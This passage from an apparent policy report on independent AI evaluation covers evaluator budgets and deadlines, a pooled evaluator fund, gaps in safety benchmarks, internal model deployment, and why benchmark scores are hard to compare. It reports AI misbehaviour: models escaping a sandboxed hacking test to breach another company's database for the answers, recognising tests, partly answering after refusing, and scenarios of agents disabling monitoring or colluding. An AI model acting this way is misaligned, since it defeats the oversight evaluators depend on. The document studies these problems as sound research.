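These budgets look small next to what a developer can spend on one kind of test. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip. At an illustrative price of $1.50 an hour, this would cost $300,000, or 2% of CAISI's annual funding. A public institute can't spend that much on every model and every danger, so it has to choose which ones to test.

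Money doesn't help much if evaluators get the model too late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. In that time they have to free up specialists, set up secure computers and decide what not to test.

In one well-documented example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. According to SecureBio's disclosure, quoted by NPR, AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the five days, then got only four. It still ran several question sets, gave the model longer tasks and tested its safeguards. In one of the longer tasks, on evading the screening of DNA orders, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that got full marks on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts had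 doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability and remained unsure whether it would work in practice. More time might have allowed them to investigate further.

Other testers of Astra were short of time too. Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because the test was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. UK AISI did not complete its tests of how well monitoring systems could watch Astra while it acted as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI, so a larger budget alone would not solve this problem for CAISI.

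Short tests can still be worth running, because a few days may be enough to find a serious problem, though they are rarely enough to rule one out. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. They found that the model would sometimes refuse a dangerous task, offer a "safer" alternative, and then include much of the answer to the original request. But SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, so it couldn't tell whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

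Evaluators accept these terms partly because they have little choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring outside evaluations, and specifying how extensive they must be, would change this. An evaluator that insists on 20 days may lose access. SecureBio's policy, set out in its principles for testing models, is to state publicly when its access was too limited for an adequate assessment. This warns readers but doesn't give the evaluators more time.

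### How many teams would be enough

The size of the shortage depends on how often developers release models. Suppose one developer releases four models in seven weeks, and each takes one team 20 business days to test. That is 80 team-days of work in 35 business days, or about 2.3 teams' worth, so this developer alone would need three teams.

That assumes evenly spaced releases. If all four models arrived in the same week, the developer would need four teams, some of which would then have nothing to do. The pace is plausible, since OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra.

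Three teams would also cover only one kind of danger, because a virologist can't usually replace a hacking expert. With five developers releasing models at this rate, testing for a single danger would take 400 team-days, enough to occupy 12 teams. If each model got three independent tests, as in the earlier probability example, 35 teams would be needed. A large organisation can field more than one team, but the few dozen organisations that exist have to cover every danger between them.

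These figures are an upper estimate in one respect, because not every release needs 20 days. An evaluator could run a short check on a minor update and save the full test for a model that seems much more capable. Testing also gets faster with practice. SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6 Sol before it tested Astra (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*), so it already had the questions and earlier scores for comparison. But it is hard to decide which releases count as minor, because the developer knows most about how much a model has improved and also has the most to gain from a short test.

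### What several standards cost

The amount developers spend on meeting several standards at once is harder to estimate. A developer's testing bill combines work it would have done anyway with work that a second standard added, and system cards aren't designed to separate the two. Showing how much of the bill comes from fragmentation would require a record of staff hours and computing costs for each requirement. Without one, claims that conflicting standards are a crushing burden on developers and claims that they cost almost nothing should both be treated with caution.

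The type of repetition probably matters more than the number of standards. Once a company has set up the virology test, running it again for a regulator takes little work. A completely different test takes more work but can reveal something new. A near-duplicate, such as the same questions with a slightly different prompt, scoring rule and report format, is likely to be the least worthwhile, because the developer has to redo much of the setup and learns little about the danger.

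Small developers would feel such costs most, because the cost of setting up a test doesn't shrink with the company. Suppose an extra protocol costs $1 million in staff time and computing. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but 10% for one with $10 million. Some laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California's SB 53 does for its main requirements. The EU's strictest duties depend on a model's capabilities and training rather than its developer's revenue, so a small company with a very capable model could still face them.

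Differences between developers also create extra work for evaluators. OpenAI plans to recommend security controls to its outside testers for higher-risk work, which is a reasonable precaution because models have attacked real systems during tests. But if every developer recommends its own controls, a nonprofit that tests models from five companies may have to maintain five secure setups. If developers agreed on one set of controls, evaluators would have more time for testing, and the tests themselves could still differ.

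Anthropic and OpenAI have already saved some effort by using the same hacking tests, so neither had to invent a new set. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, all of which OpenAI or Irregular also ran on Astra.

### A pooled fund for evaluators

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem with outside evaluation is partly money and that the field needs a viable business model. Some evaluators depend on donations and others on the companies they test. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but it discloses this and never accepts payment that depends on the results.

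*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which evaluators qualify and approve a set of methods. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period so that none became too dependent on one developer.

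Five companies paying the minimum would raise $50 million a year, more than three times CAISI's current funding. A steady income would let evaluators hire specialists before a model arrived, rather than search for them in the 10 to 14 days before its release. If the five developers in the example shared teams instead of each keeping their own, 12 teams could do the work of 15.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar idea, a single body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

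Contributions to the pooled fund would be voluntary, so a company that stayed out would save money and could still release its models. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee, because a developer that rents its computing power could owe much less than one that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. A fee based on total training spending would be fairer, but companies often keep that figure secret.

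Koivula and Tlaie recognise that competitors pooling their money could raise antitrust concerns, which is one reason they want an independent nonprofit to run the fund. They also accept that paying evaluators doesn't guarantee them enough access to the models, and they suggest secure testing environments to protect companies' secrets.

Rotating evaluators would be difficult with so few specialists. OpenAI's regular red-teaming partners have learned its policies and safeguards over several launches and refined their attacks accordingly. A new team would be less likely to share the old team's assumptions, but it could easily spend most of a four-day test learning how the system works. The fund could reduce this problem by using two teams and replacing one at a time, though that would require twice as many evaluators.

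A list of approved methods could also make evaluators more alike. If the fund paid only for the virology questions everyone already uses, it would produce more results without making a shared mistake any less likely. It would do better to set aside some of its money for tests that differ from the developer's. Koivula and Tlaie want the approved methods to change as the technology does, which would leave room for such tests.

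The fund would help least with the shortage of time. SecureBio lost its fifth day with Astra because of when it had access to the model, and different funding would not have changed that. The fund could require members to give evaluators at least 20 business days, but a company rushing to release its next model could leave the fund. A legal minimum would be harder to avoid, but the law would also have to specify which releases need the full test, or evaluators would spend many of those days on minor updates.

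## Risks that existing tests miss

More evaluators and longer deadlines don't help with a danger that nobody has written a test for. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such dangers by counting how many questions in popular public benchmarks tested each risk factor in the EU Code of Practice. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that can contribute to systemic risk, from hacking to a tendency to seek power.

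### What 194,955 questions cover

The study used the public documents of five large developers to select five benchmarks that these companies had used. It added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts, and left out coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety. Nearly 60% of the resulting 194,955 questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 30% from BBQ, which tests for social bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then classified each question by which of the 22 items it tested, and one question could count towards several items.

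| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false information as fact) | About 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Reliability | About 36,000 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
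| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI models, or coming into conflict with them | 0 |

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of questions tested hallucination and 31.2% tested reliability. Prandi and colleagues describe these as shares of the questions relevant to the code, but the counts in their tables match these percentages only as shares of all questions.

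Even the large numbers overstate how much testing there is. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, and they count because a wrong answer to a factual question might be an invention, but a model that picks the wrong year for a treaty may just not know the answer. The study also reports that the benchmarks cover 88.2% of harmful manipulation, mainly by adding up the questions on hallucination and bias. A developer could ask its model all of those questions and still not know whether the model could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

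To check Gemini's labels, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters agree perfectly. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, higher than the two other models tested. This is good evidence that its labels are reliable for common categories, but weak evidence for rare ones. If hacking questions are as rare as Gemini's labels suggest, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the experts probably had none to check. The zeros are still believable, because a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model would hide its actions from a monitor.

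The study's main limitation is that it leaves out developers' private tests and newer tests of AI agents. Its survey lists SecureBio's tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but the study's 194,955 questions include none from SecureBio. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic also used 23 private hacking challenges developed with Irregular. The study also leaves out coding tests, which probably made a result of zero for automated AI research more likely, since writing software is a large part of that work.

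Prandi and colleagues knew about the confidential tests and replied that these are not part of any standardised public accountability. That is a fair defence of their main conclusion that public benchmarks alone can't show that a developer complies with the code. But their counts are a poor guide to how much testing for hacking or biological weapons takes place.

### What newer public tests add

The Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, is a more direct attempt to test for the code's four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) builds the index from 1,188 items in 19 public benchmarks and runs it on 18 models. For each item, a model gets the original, four altered versions and a scenario that places the same request among invented workplace documents and instructions. The original doesn't count towards the score,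 because the model may have seen it in training.

Users of the index can choose between a model's average score and one that counts only its worst answer to each item. Scores run up to 100, and higher is safer. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 88 on average and 73 in the worst case, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, scores 72 and 36. Across the 18 models, the worst-case score is 14 to 37 points below the average.

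Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five versions would average 90% but pass all five only 59% of the time. The worst case is still the better guide to what a persistent attacker could get, since they can keep rewording a request.

The index covers loss of control much less than the other risks. Two AI judges both scored 12,039 responses, and only 550, under 5%, concerned loss of control. This excludes responses marked by a fixed rule, so the overall share may differ. The index also mostly measures how a model behaves when it gets a harmful request. Users can adjust the score for the model's capability, but the adjustment uses a general intelligence rating, so a developer couldn't learn from it whether its model can copy itself to another server.

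Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven, but readers may not notice. In their survey of 21 people who had explored the index, 20 reported understanding what a score meant, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, of which 165 are only in English. Those 165 would not detect a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili. The catalogue also lists 137 benchmarks with stale code repositories and 96 with stale datasets. An old test can still be good, but if nobody maintains it, leaked questions won't be replaced and newly discovered attacks won't be added.

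Some risks have few tests, although Solanke is right that tests are not scarce overall. Solanke concludes that the main problem is fragmentation, including benchmarks that share metric names but measure different things. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Just 72 of the 210 specified which risks they covered, so someone choosing several benchmarks would struggle to work out which risks the set leaves out.

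### Risks and methods that the guidance leaves out

A developer can also miss a risk by testing only for the risks on an official list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the EU code recognises risks to fundamental rights in general terms but barely mentions those rights in its four specified risks. A developer could test for all four thoroughly and never check whether its model reveals personal data.

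Developers' reports on the social impacts of their models often lack detail. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They rated the detail in each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

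Part of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers searched for outside studies on these subjects but scored developers' reports even if they never mentioned them. Outsiders also can't fill some of the gaps, which is a more serious problem. They can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows how it treated its data workers, and only 8% of developers' reports covered this.

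The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover agent, propensity, safeguard or uplift tests, or assessments of whether a model can do specialist work at a professional level. It also leaves out "open-world" evaluations, an emerging type of test, and doesn't explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret results. The network expects new third-party evaluators to start with automated question sets, which is reasonable, and it directs them to other documents for several of the omitted subjects. But evaluators need agent and propensity tests to study most of the dangers that scored zero in Bench-2-CoP, so those who used only the methods in the guidance would probably end up with much the same gaps.

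Single-question tests can also miss dangers they appear to cover. Business Standard reports that an Anthropic paper published in November 2026 made this point about refusal rates. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then give the same information after a user gradually changes the context over several messages.

### Models used inside a company before release

Most outside testing happens shortly before a public release, when a developer's staff may already have been using the model for weeks. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it.

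An internal model can also be more dangerous than the version customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change the company's code or start training runs. A test of the finished product, with its filters on and no access to company systems, would reveal little about these uses.

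In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that internal models had escaped an isolated environment during a hacking test and broken into another company's database, which contained the test's answers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that one was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and another was an even more capable unreleased model. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented this, because the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI needed to know that the environment was secure before running the test.

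OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model got past its network isolation. The company now keeps frontier training cut off from the internet and assesses safety risks at several stages of development, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers they cover to describe the risks of internal use in their frameworks and to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could give a model to 200 researchers and argue that the review requirement did not yet apply.

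Whether European rules cover internal use is less certain. Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't specify whether developers must assess systemic risks from internal use, though the EU code counts a developer's own use of a model as "use". The code requires developers to give the regulator a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. A regulator can learn about a released model from users, researchers and journalists, but it may not know that an internal one exists.

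Tests tied to release might never happen if a developer doesn't release its strongest model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, summarising an Axios report, describes unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more capable than the public ones and says some employees want to restrict access to them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe. Without a separate rule for internal use, a developer that withholds a dangerous model could protect the public from misuse but also avoid the outside tests that a release would bring.

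Researchers have called for earlier tests since at least 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers test models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, before using them internally. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks before broad internal use "rather than after".

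Delaney and colleagues propose a risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They organise the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. If the concern is that an AI agent will switch off its monitoring software, the developer would test whether the agent can do this, whether it tries when a staged task gives it the chance, and whether its permissions and the company's other controls would let it succeed. The same three questions apply to an employee who might misuse the model.

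METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a similar structure to assess the agents AI companies were using internally. METR examined each company over a period, without waiting for a release, and plans to repeat the exercise. METR relied partly on models and information the participating companies shared.

Timing the tests is difficult because internal models change often. A developer might test a model on Monday, train it further on Tuesday and let it start its own training runs on Wednesday. Running a full evaluation each time would halt research. A more practical rule would require new tests after any substantial change in the model's abilities or permissions. The EU code already requires developers to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that developers decide which changes are material.

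### Why the gaps arise

Existing tests miss some risks partly because other subjects are much easier to score. Each MMLU question has one correct letter, so a computer can mark thousands of answers in seconds. To test whether an agent evades oversight, evaluators have to build a simulated workplace, give the agent a reason to misbehave and read long records of what it did. Evaluators with little time will tend to choose multiple-choice tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that popular benchmarks then attract more work because developers who top the leaderboards gain prestige, citations and trust.

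Some gaps seem to come from developers' motives rather than from difficulty. Developers used to report their models' environmental impacts fairly often, so they evidently could measure them, but Reuel and colleagues found that this reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee thought that companies didn't want to look bad. Another, from a for-profit developer, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The team interviewed only ten people, so these remarks can't show how common such motives are. Where they apply, a better benchmark would make little difference, but a legal duty to report would probably help.

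Private tests may already cover some of the other apparent gaps. Keeping dangerous questions secret is often justified, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a test is missing or hidden. Developers can't easily see one another's private tests either, so three companies could each pay for nearly the same biology test while none builds a good test for sabotage.

Each organisation may also assume that another has covered a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, in which several companies build and run an AI agent and responsibility for it becomes fragmented. Their evidence is an analysis of how the AI Act divides duties, so it doesn't show how often anyone has skipped a test for this reason. For example, a bank might build an agent on another company's model. The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, the bank tests whether the agent handles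 payments correctly, and a regulator reads both reports. If the agent then colludes with a rival bank's agent to fix prices, it might turn out that no one had tested for collusion because each assumed another had.

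## Why test results are hard to compare

Two developers can also run the same benchmark and publish scores that aren't comparable. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It is a useful historical example because it became a standard part of model launches and several developers described how they ran it.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the software still works, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The model must pass all of these tests to get credit.

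### Which tasks and which tools

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions didn't run reliably on its computers, so its scores covered 477. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it used 484 for its independent runs.

Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 80.1%. Its score on the full set of 500 could be anywhere from 76.4%, if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, to 81.0%, if it would have solved them all. A reader therefore can't tell whether it is better than a rival that scored 79% on all 500.

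The effect is probably much smaller in practice. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that in the worst case, counting the 23 tasks as failures, the score of one OpenAI model fell from 54.6% to 52.1%. Epoch AI calculates that its 16 missing tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and it expects the true effect to be far smaller because models have solved 11 of them in other runs. Dropping the 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect of OpenAI's 23 tasks may differ, but OpenAI lists them by name, so anyone with a rival's task-by-task results could drop the same 23 and recalculate.

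Tools affect results more, because a model needs software around it, often called a scaffold, to show it the files, run its commands and return the results. SWE-bench's main leaderboard accepts many kinds of scaffold, from a simple loop to systems that make several attempts and review them. SWE-bench also has a separate "Bash Only" comparison of the models themselves.

In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, so its main graph now leaves out the older results. Because all three changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the scaffold. A reader who compared one model's old score with another's new score would have credited the second model with a gain that came from the changes in testing.

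Even one sentence in the prompt can affect a model's score. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and then fail because the hidden tests still use the old name.

### Attempts and reasoning effort

Anthropic changed its set-up for almost every generation of models.

| Model | Anthropic's set-up for SWE-bench Verified |
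|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, no planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same as Claude 4, averaged over 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on, averaged over 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 runs |

The number of runs is probably the least important difference in the table. Averaging over more runs makes a score steadier but doesn't raise it. If a model solves about 80% of the 500 tasks, a single run will typically be within 1.8 points of its long-run average. Averaging five runs cuts that margin to about 0.8 points, and averaging 25 cuts it to about 0.4. OpenAI averaged four runs for o3-mini and Google averaged ten for Gemini 3, and neither choice gave its model much of an advantage.

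The rule for combining attempts can greatly change a score. The earlier biology example compared two rules for a model with a 30% chance of success on each of five independent attempts. Two stricter rules would give the same model much lower scores.

| What counts as solving a task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the five attempts | 30.0% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 83.2% |
| At least three attempts succeed | 16.3% |
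| All five attempts succeed | 0.2% |

The right rule depends on who would use the model and for what. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, so one success in five may be enough. A novice following instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure may be unable to tell the one good answer from the four bad ones, so 83.2% would exaggerate the danger. The bottom row is the relevant one for a hospital that wants the same correct answer every time.

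A reader can't convert one of these scores into another without seeing the results for each task. Suppose a second model also averages 30%, but has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. With five attempts, it would solve nearly all of the first half, for an overall score of 49.5%. Two models with identical averages can therefore be 34 points apart under the any-success rule.

Users can often set a model's reasoning effort, which is the amount of work it does before it answers. Anthropic turned reasoning on between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so part of any improvement in scores could have come from the setting rather than a better model. The size of the effect depends on the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that raising GPT-5's effort above "low" adds little to its score on finding a fact in a long document, but adds quite a few points on interpreting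 scientific charts.

The amount of work a model does at a setting such as "high" also varies between models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) than OpenAI's earlier o3 model with both set to "high". If the same setting differs between two models from one company, there is little reason to expect settings to match across companies. Token limits are easier to compare. Epoch AI allows about 2 million tokens per task, not counting text the model has already processed, and tells the model after every step how many remain.

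### Who marks the answers

Developers agreed on the scorer for SWE-bench Verified more than on anything else, since they all used the same hidden tests, but many of those tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail.

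That percentage is about 82 faulty tasks. If no model could legitimately pass any of them, the highest legitimate score on the benchmark would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers, and testing every model with the same set-up would not have fixed this.

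OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. It may have memorized some answers, guessed some unstated requirements, or benefited from tests that were too lenient. Scores are easier to compare when everyone uses the same benchmark, but its flaws then affect everyone's results.

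On other benchmarks, the scoring methods differ. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. An evaluator can extract the model's answer with a program that looks for a fixed pattern of text, or ask another model to read the response and find the answer. OpenAI found that the second method raised GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54%, but changed GPT-4.1's by less than one point. The first method penalised GPT-4o more heavily, probably because it wrote many correct answers in a form the program didn't recognise.

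OpenAI saw larger effects on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model properly uses information from earlier in a conversation. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark's default grader, GPT-4o, often marked answers wrongly, and that o3-mini did better on the samples OpenAI inspected.

| Model being tested | Score with GPT-4o as grader | Score with o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9% | 52.9% |
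| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | 39.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% |

The new grader raised every score, but not by the same amount. GPT-4.5 was clearly ahead of o3-mini under the old grader and very slightly behind it under the new one. GPT-4o's score rose even more than o3-mini's, which suggests that o3-mini, now the grader, was not marking its own answers more generously. The change was probably an improvement, but a rival's score from the default grader could no longer be compared fairly with the new scores.

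Scores can also differ because of the software that runs a benchmark and marks the answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally the same test can vary by as much as 20 points. In one case, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and after a long investigation traced them to different testing software.

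Finally, the metric can change even when the test and the model's output stay the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better, and developers use it to check how much compressing a model has harmed it. IBM Research found perplexity calculated per token, per word and per byte. For a 1,000-word passage that a model splits into 1,300 tokens and a computer stores as 6,000 bytes, a perplexity of 8 per token is the same result as 14.9 per word or 1.6 per byte. Someone who compared one model's 14.9 with another's 1.6 without checking the units would wrongly conclude that the models differed by a large amount.

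### Crossing a 50% threshold

Small differences in method matter most when a score triggers a decision. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50%. Each of these choices can put a model on either side of the line:

| Choice | Below 50% | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| How to treat 23 tasks that won't run (worked example) | Count them as failures: 243 of 500, or 48.6% | Leave them out: 243 of 477, or 50.9% |
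| How to combine five attempts (worked example) | Average them: 30% | Accept any success: 83.2% |
| How to read the answer (GPT-4o on GPQA) | Fixed pattern: about 46% | Another model: 54% |
| Who marks the answer (o3-mini on MultiChallenge) | GPT-4o: 39.9% | o3-mini: 50.2% |

The choices involved in running GPQA and MultiChallenge also arise in tests for dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, where outsiders often know much less about the set-up. GPQA and MultiChallenge don't measure dangerous capabilities themselves, and nobody has set a safety threshold of 50% on either.

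Some of these choices affect scores more than others. Leaving out 23 of 500 tasks can change a score by at most 4.6 points, so it matters only for models close to the threshold. Changing the grader changed the scores in OpenAI's table by 6 to 12 points. The rule for combining attempts can change a score by more than 50 points. A regulator with limited time should therefore settle the attempts rule first, then the grader, and deal with a few missing tasks last.

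Settling these choices would make an individual threshold meaningful, but two companies' safety decisions still wouldn't be comparable if they had set their thresholds at different levels.

### What 102,000 published results leave out

Developers described much of how they ran SWE-bench Verified, but most published results come with far less detail. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks as of June 2026, drawing on leaderboards, testing software and contributions from 30 organisations.

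They first checked for the minimum details someone would need to rerun a test. For an ordinary benchmark, these were just the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. A tight length limit can cut a model off before it reaches its conclusion, and the scorer will probably mark the answer wrong. For tests of AI agents, they also checked for details such as the evaluation plan and its limits.

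Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details. Every combination involving an agent benchmark lacked the plan and the limits. The team also looked at 180 cases in which a developer and an outside organisation both reported a model's result on the same benchmark. On average, the outside organisations supplied 16.6% of the basic details, while the developers supplied none.

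Those figures describe the records in the database, which may be less complete than the original reports. If a developer explained its settings in a footnote and the software that imported the score missed it, the settings would count as absent. The requirement also doesn't cover the prompt, the hardware or the number of attempts, so many of the 3.5% that passed would still be hard to reproduce.

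Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so there was no second score to compare. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance, because a database of published results can't include the private tests on which developers base many of their decisions about dangerous capabilities.

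When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores often differed. The gap was more than 5% in 94 of 181 such cases (51.9%). For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

This is the study's most striking result and also its least certain. There are three reasons to be careful with it:

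- The 5% cut-off ignores chance. On a test with 30 questions, two runs that differ by only two questions are 6.7 points apart.
- The team used software to match the different names that organisations give to the same thing. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, it was right only 77.4% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore compare two different tests. The same errors could also hide agreement, by treating one benchmark as two.
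- The result depends on what is counted. Among all the pairs with more than one party, only 7.2% showed a disagreement above the cut-off. The likely reason for the gap is that most of those pairs had no metric that two organisations had both reported.

Disagreements between published results can be hard to interpret. In one example from the study, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the evaluation organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the published name was too general to show which size each organisation tested. The 41-point gap is large enough that they may well have tested different ones.

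Reuel and colleagues also propose a format, the Evaluation Card, that would make such problems easier to see. Most reports give a model, a benchmark and a score. The card places each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels. For example, take a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH". The card would show that this is an accuracy score (the metric) on advanced problems (the split) in MATH-500 (the benchmark), taken from Artificial Analysis's collection of tests (the composite) and belonging to the MATH group (the family). A reader can then see that a score of 0.847 on a different part of the MATH group doesn't necessarily contradict the first score.

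Each card also shows whether details needed to repeat the test are missing, how completely the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports disagree. Researchers can see the missing settings by name, while policymakers, who told the team in interviews that they had little time for technical detail, get a plain sentence instead.

The format uses results that already exist, so nobody has to fill in another form. It does not grade developers, and an incomplete card is still usable. But a complete card shows only that someone documented the test well, and a developer could present it as proof that the test was good. The completeness score also depends heavily on whether the project had collected a description of the benchmark. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired information. Among the benchmarks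 reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and those without one scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects how few descriptions the project had collected, and may understate what the benchmarks' creators have published elsewhere.

Better records seem to help. The cards take their scores from Every Eval Ever, a shared database and reporting format that IBM Research and others maintain. When that team reran some published tests and put the old and new scores into the common format, the scores mostly agreed. Where they didn't, the team could find the mistake in the procedure.

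### Different tests, and different measures with the same name

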